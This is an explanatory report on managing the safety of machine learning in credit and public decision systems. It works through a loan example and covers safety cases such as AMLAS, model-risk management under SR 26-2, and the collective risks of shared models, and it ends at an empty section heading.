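# Managing the safety of machine learning in business and government decision systems

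## How machine learning works inside decision systems and how it fails

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. For example, a lender that wants to predict who will repay can give a learning program the records of several thousand old loans, and the program produces a formula that fits them. That formula is a model, meaning a mathematical rule learned from data that turns inputs into a score, prediction, text or action. Insurers use models to price policies, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and public agencies to choose which claims to check. The practice is already common in finance. About 54% of the firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were at least piloting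 AI for credit risk modelling, and 86% of the firms in a UK regulators' survey used AI of some kind, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

A machine learning model is one part of a decision system. The system also includes the data feeds, thresholds, software, staff and procedures that turn the model's output into a decision to approve or refuse someone. Most failures, and most ways to address them, involve how these parts work together.

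### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a £5,000 loan. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own decisions. It may have built the model itself or bought it from a provider, an organisation that builds or supplies models.

The bank's software starts with a data feed containing the applicant's answers on the form, her history as a customer, and her score from a credit bureau, a company that gathers payment records from many lenders. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter, with text from 2007, in the US bank supervisor's manual for its examiners, describes one gap in such data. Some banks have not told the bureaus their customers' credit limits, and a bureau's scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance instead. Suppose this applicant owes £900 on a card with a £4,000 limit, and the most she has ever owed on it is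 £1,000. She is using 22.5% of her credit, but if the limit is missing and the model uses her highest balance, it calculates 90% and her bureau score drops.

The bank's model combines that score with the rest of the feed and returns, say, a 13% probability that she will default. A correct file would have given 7%. To reach a decision, the bank compares this probability with a threshold, which managers choose by weighing the income from extra approvals against the extra losses. This bank refuses at 12% and above, but it sends every case between 10% and 14% to a loan officer, who can override the result. The officer opens her file, sees a card that looks close to its limit, and lets the refusal stand.

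Some human reviews of a model's output are much more substantial than others. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The banks reported that models mostly support staff who make the decision, but small retail loans often go through automatically, and at some banks the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask. The sample is small, and the ECB's account relies on what the banks said about themselves.

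The last part of the system is the outcome. When the bank approves a loan, it eventually learns whether the borrower repays. This applicant never got the loan, so nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

### What 88.8% accuracy conceals

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and 800 of them would default if they got one. If we leave out the loan officers for now, the bank's model and threshold lead it to refuse 600 of those 800. It also refuses 920 of the 9,200 applicants who would repay, or one in ten.

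| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,280 | 200 | 8,480 |
| Refused | 920 | 600 | 1,520 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The system decides correctly for 8,880 people, or 88.8%. But of the 1,520 people it refuses, 920, or about 61%, would have repaid. Applicants who would repay outnumber those who would default by more than eleven to one, so wrongly refusing 10% of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing 75% of the defaulters.

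Accuracy is also misleading because a bank that approved every applicant would be right 92% of the time but would have four times as many defaults.

A real lender could not fill in this table, because it would not know whether the 1,520 applicants it refused would have repaid. Its records would show only that 200 of the 8,480 loans it made, or 2.4%, went bad. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data that include people a lender would normally refuse, because a company making micro-loans in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of arrears, compared with 39% of the loans the company had approved in its usual way. A lender that tests a new model only on past customers is therefore testing it on people who are more likely to repay than those who will apply. In the paper's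 simulation, such a test put the bad rate among approved loans at 1.4%, but the rate was about 21% when the test used applicants representative of everyone who applied.

### Error, harm and safety

Whether a wrong prediction does harm depends on what happens next. Two of the 920 sound applicants count the same in the table, but one gets the same loan from another bank the next morning and loses only an hour, while the other loses the flat she was about to rent.

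Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose human cost exceeds some threshold of severity; milder outcomes are not safety matters. Risk is the expected cost, which one can calculate when one knows the odds. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the odds, which people could in principle learn but often cannot in practice.

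Ordinary training deals with only part of this. It looks for the model *h* that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

Here X is what the bank knows about an applicant, Y is what the applicant later does, and L, the loss function, measures how bad each combination of prediction and result is. Since nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, the program minimises the average loss over past examples instead. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, the bank in the example has an average loss of 0.112, which is its error rate.

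Put in money and the picture changes. Say a default costs the bank £5,000 and a lost good customer £500. Approving everybody would cost £400 per applicant on average, while the model brings that down to £146, so the bank is right to be pleased with it. But the £500 is the bank's loss and leaves out the applicant's. If each mistaken refusal also costs the person refused more than about £2,760, in dearer credit or a missed tenancy, then the model does more damage than approving everyone would have done. (That sum ignores what default does to borrowers, which would pull the other way.)

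Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered the same conflict in a project on loans for solar panels in rural India. Applicants want approval, the lender wants people who will repay, and society wants fair treatment of religious and caste groups. Adding the applicant's surname as an input, which strongly indicates religion and caste in that region, raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, and so more harmful from society's point of view.

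Their definition gives whoever sets the severity threshold a lot of discretion over what counts as a safety problem. They place a biased job advertisement outside safety because its damage is delayed and hypothetical. Someone who never saw the advertisement for a better-paid job might disagree, and a deployer could exclude most of its system's harms from safety by setting the threshold high enough.

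Harm can also occur without a malfunction. In the case of the missing credit limit, each model worked as designed on the data it received. Engineers distinguish reliability, how often a component performs as specified, from safety, whether the whole system prevents accidents. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early makes the tank safe even with thin walls. For the bank, retraining the model until it refuses 700 sound applicants instead of 920 is like thickening the walls. The equivalent of a valve would be a rule that staff confirm any surprising bureau entry with the applicant before refusing her, or an appeal that can reverse the decision within days.

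### Why learned components are hard to specify and test

A programmer can check an interest calculator against a written specification, because there is one right answer for each combination of sum, rate and term. Nobody can write such a specification for a credit model, since a bank that could state exactly which applicants will repay would not need to learn the rule from data. *Safety* concludes that engineers should treat every model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong.

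A set of examples chosen by people takes the place of the specification. The FDIC puts the usual minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, for whom the modeller has to guess whether they would have repaid. Banks differ on what makes an account "bad". If the definition or the sample changes, the same learning program produces a different model.

The training examples can also contain patterns that won't hold in the future. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of the most predictive inputs reflected contracts that required staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern would not last. The team noticed this because it had insisted on a model made of rules that people could read. A test on more data from the same years would not have revealed the problem, because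 the pattern held in those years too.

Errors are more common where training examples are few. The IBM data included one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. For such a person, the model's answer comes almost entirely from its inductive bias, the assumptions a learning method uses to fill gaps between examples. The IBM team sent such cases to a human. The bank's review band would miss them because it covers only scores close to the threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that distance from the threshold is a poor guide to confidence in regions with no training data. An applicant with a very unusual record may score 2% or 40%, and in either case no officer would review the application.

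This problem barely changes overall accuracy. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants have unusual records, and the error rate among them is 50% instead of 11.2%, there are 39 more mistakes and accuracy falls from 88.8% to 88.4%, a change that few managers would question.

These problems get worse over time. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment. This keeps the model stable enough to audit but leaves it exposed to drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes a model less accurate than when its developers tested it.

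### From one bank to many

Everything described so far happens at the individual level, within one deployment. At the collective level, the combined behaviour of many decision systems can produce failures that no single deployer's tests would reveal. This can happen in three ways.

The simplest is a common cause. Suppose every applicant whom the bank refuses tries four more banks. If each of the five banks independently and wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants, the chance that all five refuse a given sound applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. Out of 9,200 sound applicants, probably none goes without a loan. If the banks use the same model with the same data and threshold, all five refuse the same 920 sound applicants, who go without a loan. Each bank measures 88.8% accuracy in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own figures which case it is in. Real markets lie somewhere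 between these extremes. Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or very similar models by many organisations to make the same kind of decision.

Institutions that share a supplier can fail from a common cause even if they don't share a credit model. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article on the UK survey, gives the example of a faulty software update that makes several institutions miscalculate their risks on the same day. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used models from OpenAI, so one fault might affect many firms. The danger is different for a firm that uses such a model to draft emails than for one that uses it to make lending decisions, and none of the banks in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring.

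When one system's output is another's input, a failure in one can trigger failures in others, which is called a cascade. The credit limit that the card issuer did not report distorted the bureau's score, which in turn distorted the bank's. Every lender that consults the bureau receives the lowered score. If the applicant then borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and misses a payment, that also enters her file, and her next score is lower because of a real missed payment.

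Systems can react to one another through a market or population they share, even without a common supplier or data link. Suppose all 1,520 people refused by the first bank apply to a second bank, which normally has 10,000 applicants, 8% of whom would default. It now has 11,520 applicants, of whom 1,400, or 12.2%, would default. Its losses rise even though its model hasn't changed. If it responds by tightening its threshold, it sends a larger and riskier group on to a third bank. Such loops can run much faster in financial trading, and 凤凰网 reports the concern that programs trading on similar signals could amplify price swings.

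### Five views and the questions that divide them

One view of how to govern these failures is that each deployment needs its own safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Another is that institutions should be required to manage model risk, the possibility of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. They would do this chiefly through validation, in which people independent of the developers check that the model is fit for its intended use. A third view is that safety depends on the whole organisation, including the loan officer's workload and whether anyone reads the complaints. Each of these approaches covers only one deployer at a time. A fourth view is that regulators must supervise systems collectively. The argument for it starts from the example of the five banks, where the models had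 identical accuracy and 920 people were rejected by all five.

The opposing view, that shared models and existing controls are safe enough, has support in the industry. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, consulted a group of these firms in late 2025. The firms, which would have to follow any rules specific to AI, saw no immediate need for them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

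The views part on five questions of fact:

- Do tests before launch predict performance in use? Safety cases and validation both lose much of their value if the answer is no.
- Do human reviewers catch the errors? Existing controls lean heavily on them, and those who look to the whole organisation doubt that a reviewer helps without time, information and authority.
- Do different organisations' models make the same mistakes? The nearer the truth lies to the 920, the stronger the case for collective supervision.
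- Do interacting systems amplify one another's actions, or do their differences cancel out?
- Can dependence on shared suppliers be contained by contracts, back-ups and exit plans that each deployer arranges for itself, or does it take an authority that can see all of them at once?

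## The view that each deployment needs its own safety case

Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require companies to explain in writing why their systems are safe, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Many safety engineers want the same rule for machine learning, so that no organisation runs a system until someone has argued, with evidence, that it is safe for the specific use and setting.

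One argument for this rule is that an organization deploying a model can find faults that the people affected cannot. The woman whose bank refused her a loan because of a missing credit limit cannot inspect the model or learn how many people like her the bank turns down. The bank can investigate both before it refuses anyone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that manufacturers should have to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, rather than relying on investigations after accidents.

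The words "in this setting" also matter because the harm a model does depends on how it is used. A credit model may do little damage at a bank where officers check every refusal, but a great deal at one that refuses people automatically. Similarly, how reliable a cancer-screening model needs to be depends on how closely an independent clinician checks its output. A provider's own test results therefore can't establish whether a model is safe in a particular deployer's setting.

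A written safety case also gives critics a stated argument to challenge. If the bank reports only that its model is 88.8% accurate, readers have to guess why the bank thought that was enough.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "loan officers correct wrong bureau entries before refusing anyone". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as an audit of 500 refusals. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that the auditor drew the 500 files at random from last quarter's refusals and compared each one with the applicant's card statements. If the branch manager had picked the files, the audit report would look much the same but would barely support the claim.

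Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols with separate boxes for the setting and the assumptions. When an assumption stops being true, a reader can see which claims are no longer supported.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the main claim as a contract:

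for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever an input i meets the assumptions A, the system's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. Suppose the bank's contract assumes that every file shows the limit on each credit card. The file of the applicant with the missing limit doesn't meet this assumption, so the bank can refuse her without breaking the contract. Burton therefore also requires an argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in use. Because nobody can check every possible input, he makes the condition probabilistic, so that the guarantee must hold for at least an agreed share of the inputs the system will encounter.

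### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for building a safety case is called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each of which ends with one part of the written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the full process. Paterson and colleagues explain the stages using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs.

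In the scoping stage, the team starts from the safety requirements for the whole car and identifies those the learned component must meet. In the example, the component must detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames. Missing 5% of frames is tolerable because each sign appears in many frames, whereas a loan applicant is usually assessed only once. The stage produces this list of requirements and an argument linking it to the car's hazards.

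**Requirements.** Engineers then turn the list into quantities they can measure on a model. The three requirements become a minimum of 0.90 on a standard score for object detection, which the model must also reach in rain, fog and glare and when signs are dirty or damaged. The team uses experts or simulations to check that the new requirements keep the meaning of the originals. This stage produces the machine-learning requirements, the results of that check and an argument that the numbers are appropriate.

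The next step is to write requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team in the example has photographs from Germany, so it removes signs that don't occur on British roads. It also finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. This stage produces three data sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one that the developers don't see. A log records where all the data came from.

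During learning, developers train many candidate models, note the reason for each design choice in a development log, and run internal tests. If several candidates pass, the team chooses among them by weighing missed signs against false alarms, and it has to write down why.

During verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data withheld from the developers. They include many difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Sometimes they can also prove mathematically that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, although such proofs don't yet scale to many of the large networks used in industry. They produce the test results and a justification of the tests.

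In the final stage, deployment, the team lists what it has assumed about the hardware, software and surroundings, tests the model inside the real system, and plans how to monitor it. Monitoring matters because some hazards appear only in use. During clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, staff found that it could give the right diagnosis but an incomplete map of the diseased tissue, a hazard the designers had missed.

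The order of the stages is not rigid, and after a failure in verification the team may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. Richard Hawkins, one of the creators of AMLAS, and his colleagues have also applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, and another project used it for a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was. These projects show that people can use the method from start to finish, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it. Paterson and colleagues say their evaluation of their own method is still under way.

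### Four ways to make the loan system safer

A safety case can only describe the safety a system has, so the bank needs design measures to include in the case. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply four kinds of design measures from general engineering to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using models that people can read and inputs causally connected to the outcome. The bank could use the underlying payment records instead of the bureau's score, and calculate an applicant's credit utilization only when the file shows her limit. This would rule out the error that led to the mistaken refusal. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's view, an explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model doesn't count as inherently safe design, because it isn't the rule the model follows.

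Safety reserves are the extra strength that an engineer builds into a bridge. The equivalent for a model is to choose the *h* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

Here θ stands for conditions the bank is unsure about, R(h, θ) is the model's expected loss under them, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best possible model for those conditions. Suppose the bank's current model loses £146 per applicant in normal times and £260 in a recession, while a rival loses £155 and £210. If the best possible losses are £146 and £200, the current model's worst ratio of R(h, θ) to R*(θ) is 1.30 and the rival's is about 1.06. The bank should therefore choose the rival, even though it loses slightly more in normal times.

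Reserves can also apply to groups of people. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting the risk of harm for a protected group to 5/4 of the risk for everyone else. Suppose that 2,000 of the bank's 9,200 sound applicants belong to such a group, and that the bank mistakenly refuses 250 of them, out of 920 mistaken refusals in total. The group's rate of mistaken refusals is 12.5%, against 9.3% for the others. The ratio is 1.34, which exceeds the limit of 1.25, even though the bank's overall rate is still 10%.

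Safe failure means that a system breaks down without causing harm, as a fuse does when it blows. A model can pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. The bank already does this for scores near its threshold, and it could do the same for any applicant unlike those in the training data, whatever her score. But unlike a train, which can stop, a loan decision has no obvious safe state. Refusal can hurt the applicant, approval can hurt both her and the bank, and even a short delay can hurt someone who must pay a deposit by Friday.

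Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and warnings. The bank could audit a sample of refusals each month, tell applicants which bureau entry counted most against them, and offer an appeal. Its modelling software could warn an analyst who is about to test a new model only on past customers. These safeguards depend on busy people carrying them out properly, and the risk that they won't is a hazard of the organisation more than of the model.

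### A short safety case for the lender

Suppose the bank wants to replace a process in which officers decide every application. Its main claim might be: "For personal loans of up to £5,000 to adults applying online in the UK, the new decision system causes no more serious harm to applicants than the old process did." The bank would define serious harm as losing a home or a job, or taking on unpayable debt, because of a wrong decision.

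The argument is that serious harm occurs only when a wrong decision stays in force long enough to cause it. Three supporting claims describe limits on wrong decisions, and a fourth describes a limit on how long they last.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are refusals caused by a wrong bureau record | Staff check 3,000 random decisions against original documents and find none | Whether next year's files will resemble these |
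| The model refuses no more than 13% of applicants who would repay | The bank approves 500 applicants at random and waits to see who repays | Whether the rate is much higher in small groups |
| An officer decides every application with an unusual record | The detector catches 190 of 200 unusual files set aside for the test | The ten it missed, and kinds of file that nobody thought of |
| The bank reverses a wrong refusal within five working days | In a trial, staff settle 95 of 100 appeals in time | People who never appeal |

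The evidence for the second row is expensive. Of 500 random applicants, about 460 would repay, and the model would have refused about 46 of those. This gives an estimate of 10% with a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the claim is set at 13%. The model would also have refused about 30 applicants in the sample who go on to default. At £5,000 each, these defaults cost the bank £150,000.

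The case also lists its assumptions, for instance that the bureau doesn't change its file format and that each officer handles no more than 40 files a day. If an assumption fails, the bank stops automatic refusals until it has reviewed the case.

A careful reviewer should not accept this case as it stands. The test already contradicts the word "every" in the third claim. The case also lacks a comparison with the old process, because nobody recorded how much harm that process did. The reviewer could reasonably let the system approve loans automatically while officers keep making every refusal. The bank could then narrow its main claim to match.

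### Three thousand cases without a failure

The 3,000 files in the first row come from a short calculation. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs enough tests that a system failing at that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

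If one test fails, the number of cases needed rises to about 4,740. A retrained model is a different model, so strictly the count starts again. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, the bank would need three billion cases without a failure, which would take 300,000 years at 10,000 applications a year.

The calculation also depends on the cases being independent and resembling those in real use. If 2% of applicants hold a card whose issuer doesn't report limits, and one in ten of them is mistakenly refused as a result, the true failure rate is 2 in 1,000, twice the permitted level. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain about six such failures. But if the bank draws its 3,000 files from existing customers and none of them holds that card, it will find no failures and wrongly claim that the rate is within the permitted level, even though its statistics appear sound.

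For this reason, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its reliability estimates on an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. Burton doubts that anyone can describe this perfectly for a complex system, so he treats every measured failure rate as an approximation. He would support these rates with other evidence, including targeted searches for weaknesses in the model and checks on the safeguards that catch its errors. The profile is easier to estimate for a lender than for a self-driving car, because the lender has records of everyone who applied. Those records go out of date when the lender advertises to new customers or the economy changes.

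### Joining machine learning to safety engineering

The National Academies committee studied cars, medical robots, power grids and similar physical systems as they stood at the end of 2024. Its central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures and rarely work together. In Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

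The National Academies compared an image-recognition accuracy of 97% with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, since the first figure counts errors per picture and engineers often set targets like the second per hour of operation. Still, the gap is too large for better training alone to close. The committee proposes building systems that stay safe when the model is wrong. For example, a car might carry radar as well as cameras, and slow down when its vision system's confidence is low.

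The committee would also change how developers set targets. In the approach the National Academies describe as promising, a team lists the situations a system will face, sets an accuracy target for each, and collects training data until the model meets those targets. A lender's list might include recent immigrants, self-employed people, and borrowers who missed payments during an illness. Separate targets would expose errors on unusual applicants, which barely affect the model's overall accuracy.

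A separate team should do the verification, writing its own data requirements and collecting its own data. The committee also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, because disagreement among them is a sign that something is missing.

One of its findings limits what any safety case can show. A system needs some way to notice inputs unlike those it was trained on, and engineers test this detector on existing examples of unusual inputs. They have to assume that these resemble the unusual inputs the system will receive later, which nobody can check before deployment. The lender's third claim has this weakness, so the bank would need to keep collecting unusual cases and retraining after launch. The findings are an expert committee's judgements rather than experimental results, but the reasoning behind this one is hard to dispute.

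### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent critic to raise this problem of confirmation bias. The bank's developers might test on existing customers because those files are handy, and feel no need to look further when the results are good.

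The best-known example involves a military aircraft rather than machine learning. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In passages reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he wrote that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A bank that has used credit scoring for decades could easily make the same assumption about its system.

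Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to create AMLAS, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it. Quantifying confidence in the argument doesn't obviously help either, since *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that such calculations would give trustworthy results in practice.

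A more promising reply is to require reviewers other than the developers to record every reason they can find to think a claim false. The bank could not launch until it had answered each one or openly accepted the risk. A reviewer might point out that all 3,000 files come from existing customers and ask whether new applicants have the same card issuers. The developers would have to draw a new sample to answer this, rather than repeat that they found no failures. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave wanted a similar change of attitude and proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

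The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, though, so adding a reviewer is not enough. The reviewer needs access to the data and the power to delay a launch, and whoever signs the case should see any unresolved doubts.

With those conditions, the objection applies only to careless safety cases. The remedy is plausible but has had little testing.

### From stop signs to loans

AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, as a typical credit model does. Its stages on data, learning, verification and deployment would need little change at a bank. The difficulty comes before these stages, because Hawkins and colleagues take the safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk as given. They suggest deriving that level from an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts, users and other stakeholders. This works well when those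 people broadly agree, as they do about preventing road collisions.

In lending, people may not agree on what counts as safer. Suppose the bank raises its threshold from 12% to 14% and approves 200 more people, of whom 174 repay and 26 default. The change makes applicants safer only if a default hurts a borrower less than about 6.7 times as much as a mistaken refusal hurts the person refused. A debt adviser and a campaigner for wider access to credit could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the system had become safer, and more testing would not settle their disagreement.

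The National Academies say that, even for physical systems, defining tolerable risk requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. Their study covers only physical harm to people, property and the environment, and leaves out fairness and financial inequality. Their engineering advice may still help a lender, but they don't offer it as a way to decide which financial harms are acceptable.

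Evidence is also harder to get. A test driver can see that a car has missed a stop sign, but lenders and employers don't learn how the people they turned away would have done. A bank can find out by approving some applicants at random and accepting the losses, but few employers would hire at random to test a model. A benefits agency can often find out whether it was right to flag a claim as suspicious by investigating it. But if it stops payments during the investigation, an innocent claimant is harmed before the agency discovers the mistake.

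Even a standard safety measure can have different effects in different deployments. Engineers often make a system safer by narrowing the conditions in which it operates, for example by preventing a car from driving itself in fog. A bank could do the same by accepting only applicants who closely resemble its past customers. Its error rate would fall, but recent immigrants and young people with short credit histories would have to borrow elsewhere.

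A safety case can still be useful to a bank, but a single claim that the system is "acceptably safe" would hide the disagreement. The bank could make separate claims about people it wrongly refuses, people it lends too much to, and differences between groups. For each claim, it could state who chose the limit and who objected. A public agency could let elected representatives set those limits, but it is less clear who, other than the regulator, has the standing to set them for a private bank.

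## The view that institutions should be obliged to manage model risk

A safety case covers one system in one setting, but a large bank may run hundreds of models. Some score loan applicants, others flag suspicious payments or forecast withdrawals, and many use other models' outputs as inputs. Bank supervisors and legislators therefore want every organisation that relies on models to have permanent staff, rules and records for managing model risk, and to put most of its effort into the models that could do the most harm.

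Supporters of an obligation are partly concerned with what happens after a model is launched. For example, a bank's project team builds a model and moves to other work, and two years later nobody remembers that the training data left out self-employed applicants. A standing duty makes someone responsible for knowing about such gaps and for keeping track of all the bank's models, so that when a credit bureau changes its files, the bank can find out which systems use them.

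The argument for obliging institutions to manage model risk is economic. In the loan example, a mistaken refusal costs the bank £500 but may cost the applicant several thousand. Without an obligation, a bank will spend only as much on checking as its own losses justify, which may be much less than applicants would want. Careful banks also launch later than careless ones and may lose customers to them, unless both have the same duty.

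Grading the duties keeps the workload manageable. Suppose a bank has 400 models and a full independent review of one takes 60 working days. Reviewing them all every year would take 24,000 days, or 120 reviewers working 200 days each. If the bank gives the full review to the 40 most important models, 20 days to the next 110 and two days to the remaining 250, it needs 5,100 days, or about 26 reviewers. This is only safe if the bank ranks its models correctly. Grading also appeals to regulators who want to encourage AI, such as Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who argued in July 2026 that low-risk uses should be regulated more lightly, as Campbell reports in *Bowman* (2026).

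### Taking the loan model through the process

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), a 2026 letter to banks issued jointly by three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC, describes most of the steps. They would be much the same for the British lender in the earlier example, whose supervisor published similar principles in 2023.

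The bank begins with an inventory, a register of every model it is building or using. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation draft in June 2026 titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It lists details an inventory might include, such as a model's approved and prohibited uses, data sources, known limitations, test findings, responsible staff and links to other models. The loan model's entry would state that the bank approved it for personal loans of up to £5,000, that the head of lending is responsible for it, and that it depends on a credit bureau's score. The FSB reports that some large banks keep their inventories in dedicated software that traces such dependencies, while some with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets.

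Next, staff rank the model, which under the US scheme means weighing its materiality together with its inherent risk. Materiality combines exposure, meaning how much business depends on the model's output, with the importance of the model's purpose. Inherent risk rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. The regulators give portfolio size as one possible measure of exposure. The bank's 8,480 approved loans come to £42.4 million at most. At a bank with £50 billion of mortgages, that is less than a tenth of 1% of lending, and staff could reasonably rank the model near the bottom. But the same model decides 10,000 applications and wrongly refuses 920 people. If the bank measured exposure by the number of applicants instead, the model would get 60 days of review rather than two.

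Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The US regulators want "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, then compare its predictions with what happened. For the loan model, a good validator would ask the bureau how it scores a customer whose credit limit is missing. The bureau may refuse to answer because its formula is a trade secret. The regulators still expect the bank to understand and test a model it buys, and the FSB's draft suggests extra testing and closer human oversight when a supplier won't disclose enough. The validator could compare 500 refused applications with the applicants' card statements and find the fault. The validator could then approve the model only if an officer checks every file that lacks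 a limit.

Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. Defaults are an obvious thing to track, but they arrive months late, and a mistaken refusal never produces one. Lenders therefore also watch for drift in the applications themselves, often with a number called the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in group i when the bank tested the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose a card issuer stops reporting credit limits, and the share of applicants who seem to be using over 80% of their credit rises from 10% to 16%. With two groups, those above 80% and everyone else, the index is about 0.03. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 is stable, so the change triggers no alert, even though an extra 600 of every 10,000 applicants now look overstretched. A simple count of files with missing limits would show the problem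 within days, but the bank will think to count them only if the validator's finding reached the people who designed the monitoring.

Change control means that someone other than the person who wants a change must approve it, and that the bank can return to the previous version. It has to cover changes in how the bank uses the model as well as retraining. When managers move the refusal threshold from 12% to 14%, the model stays the same but 200 more people get loans. If the bank starts using the model for £20,000 car loans, the US regulators advise a fresh analysis of the new use. Suppliers make changes too, and the FSB describes international banks that require notice of changes in their contracts and check suppliers' release notes for AI features that nobody at the bank approved.

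When something goes wrong, the bank needs a record of the incident and a way to fix the problem. In the case of the missing limits, it would stop automatic refusals on the affected files, find the people it had already refused, reassess their applications and tell the bureau. SR 26-2 does not require the bank to report such an incident to a supervisor.

Before the bank eventually retires the model, staff should check which other systems use its output. If the system that sets overdraft limits reads the loan score, it may treat a missing score as zero and cut thousands of limits overnight. The bank also needs to keep the old version and its records to answer complaints from people it refused.

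### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

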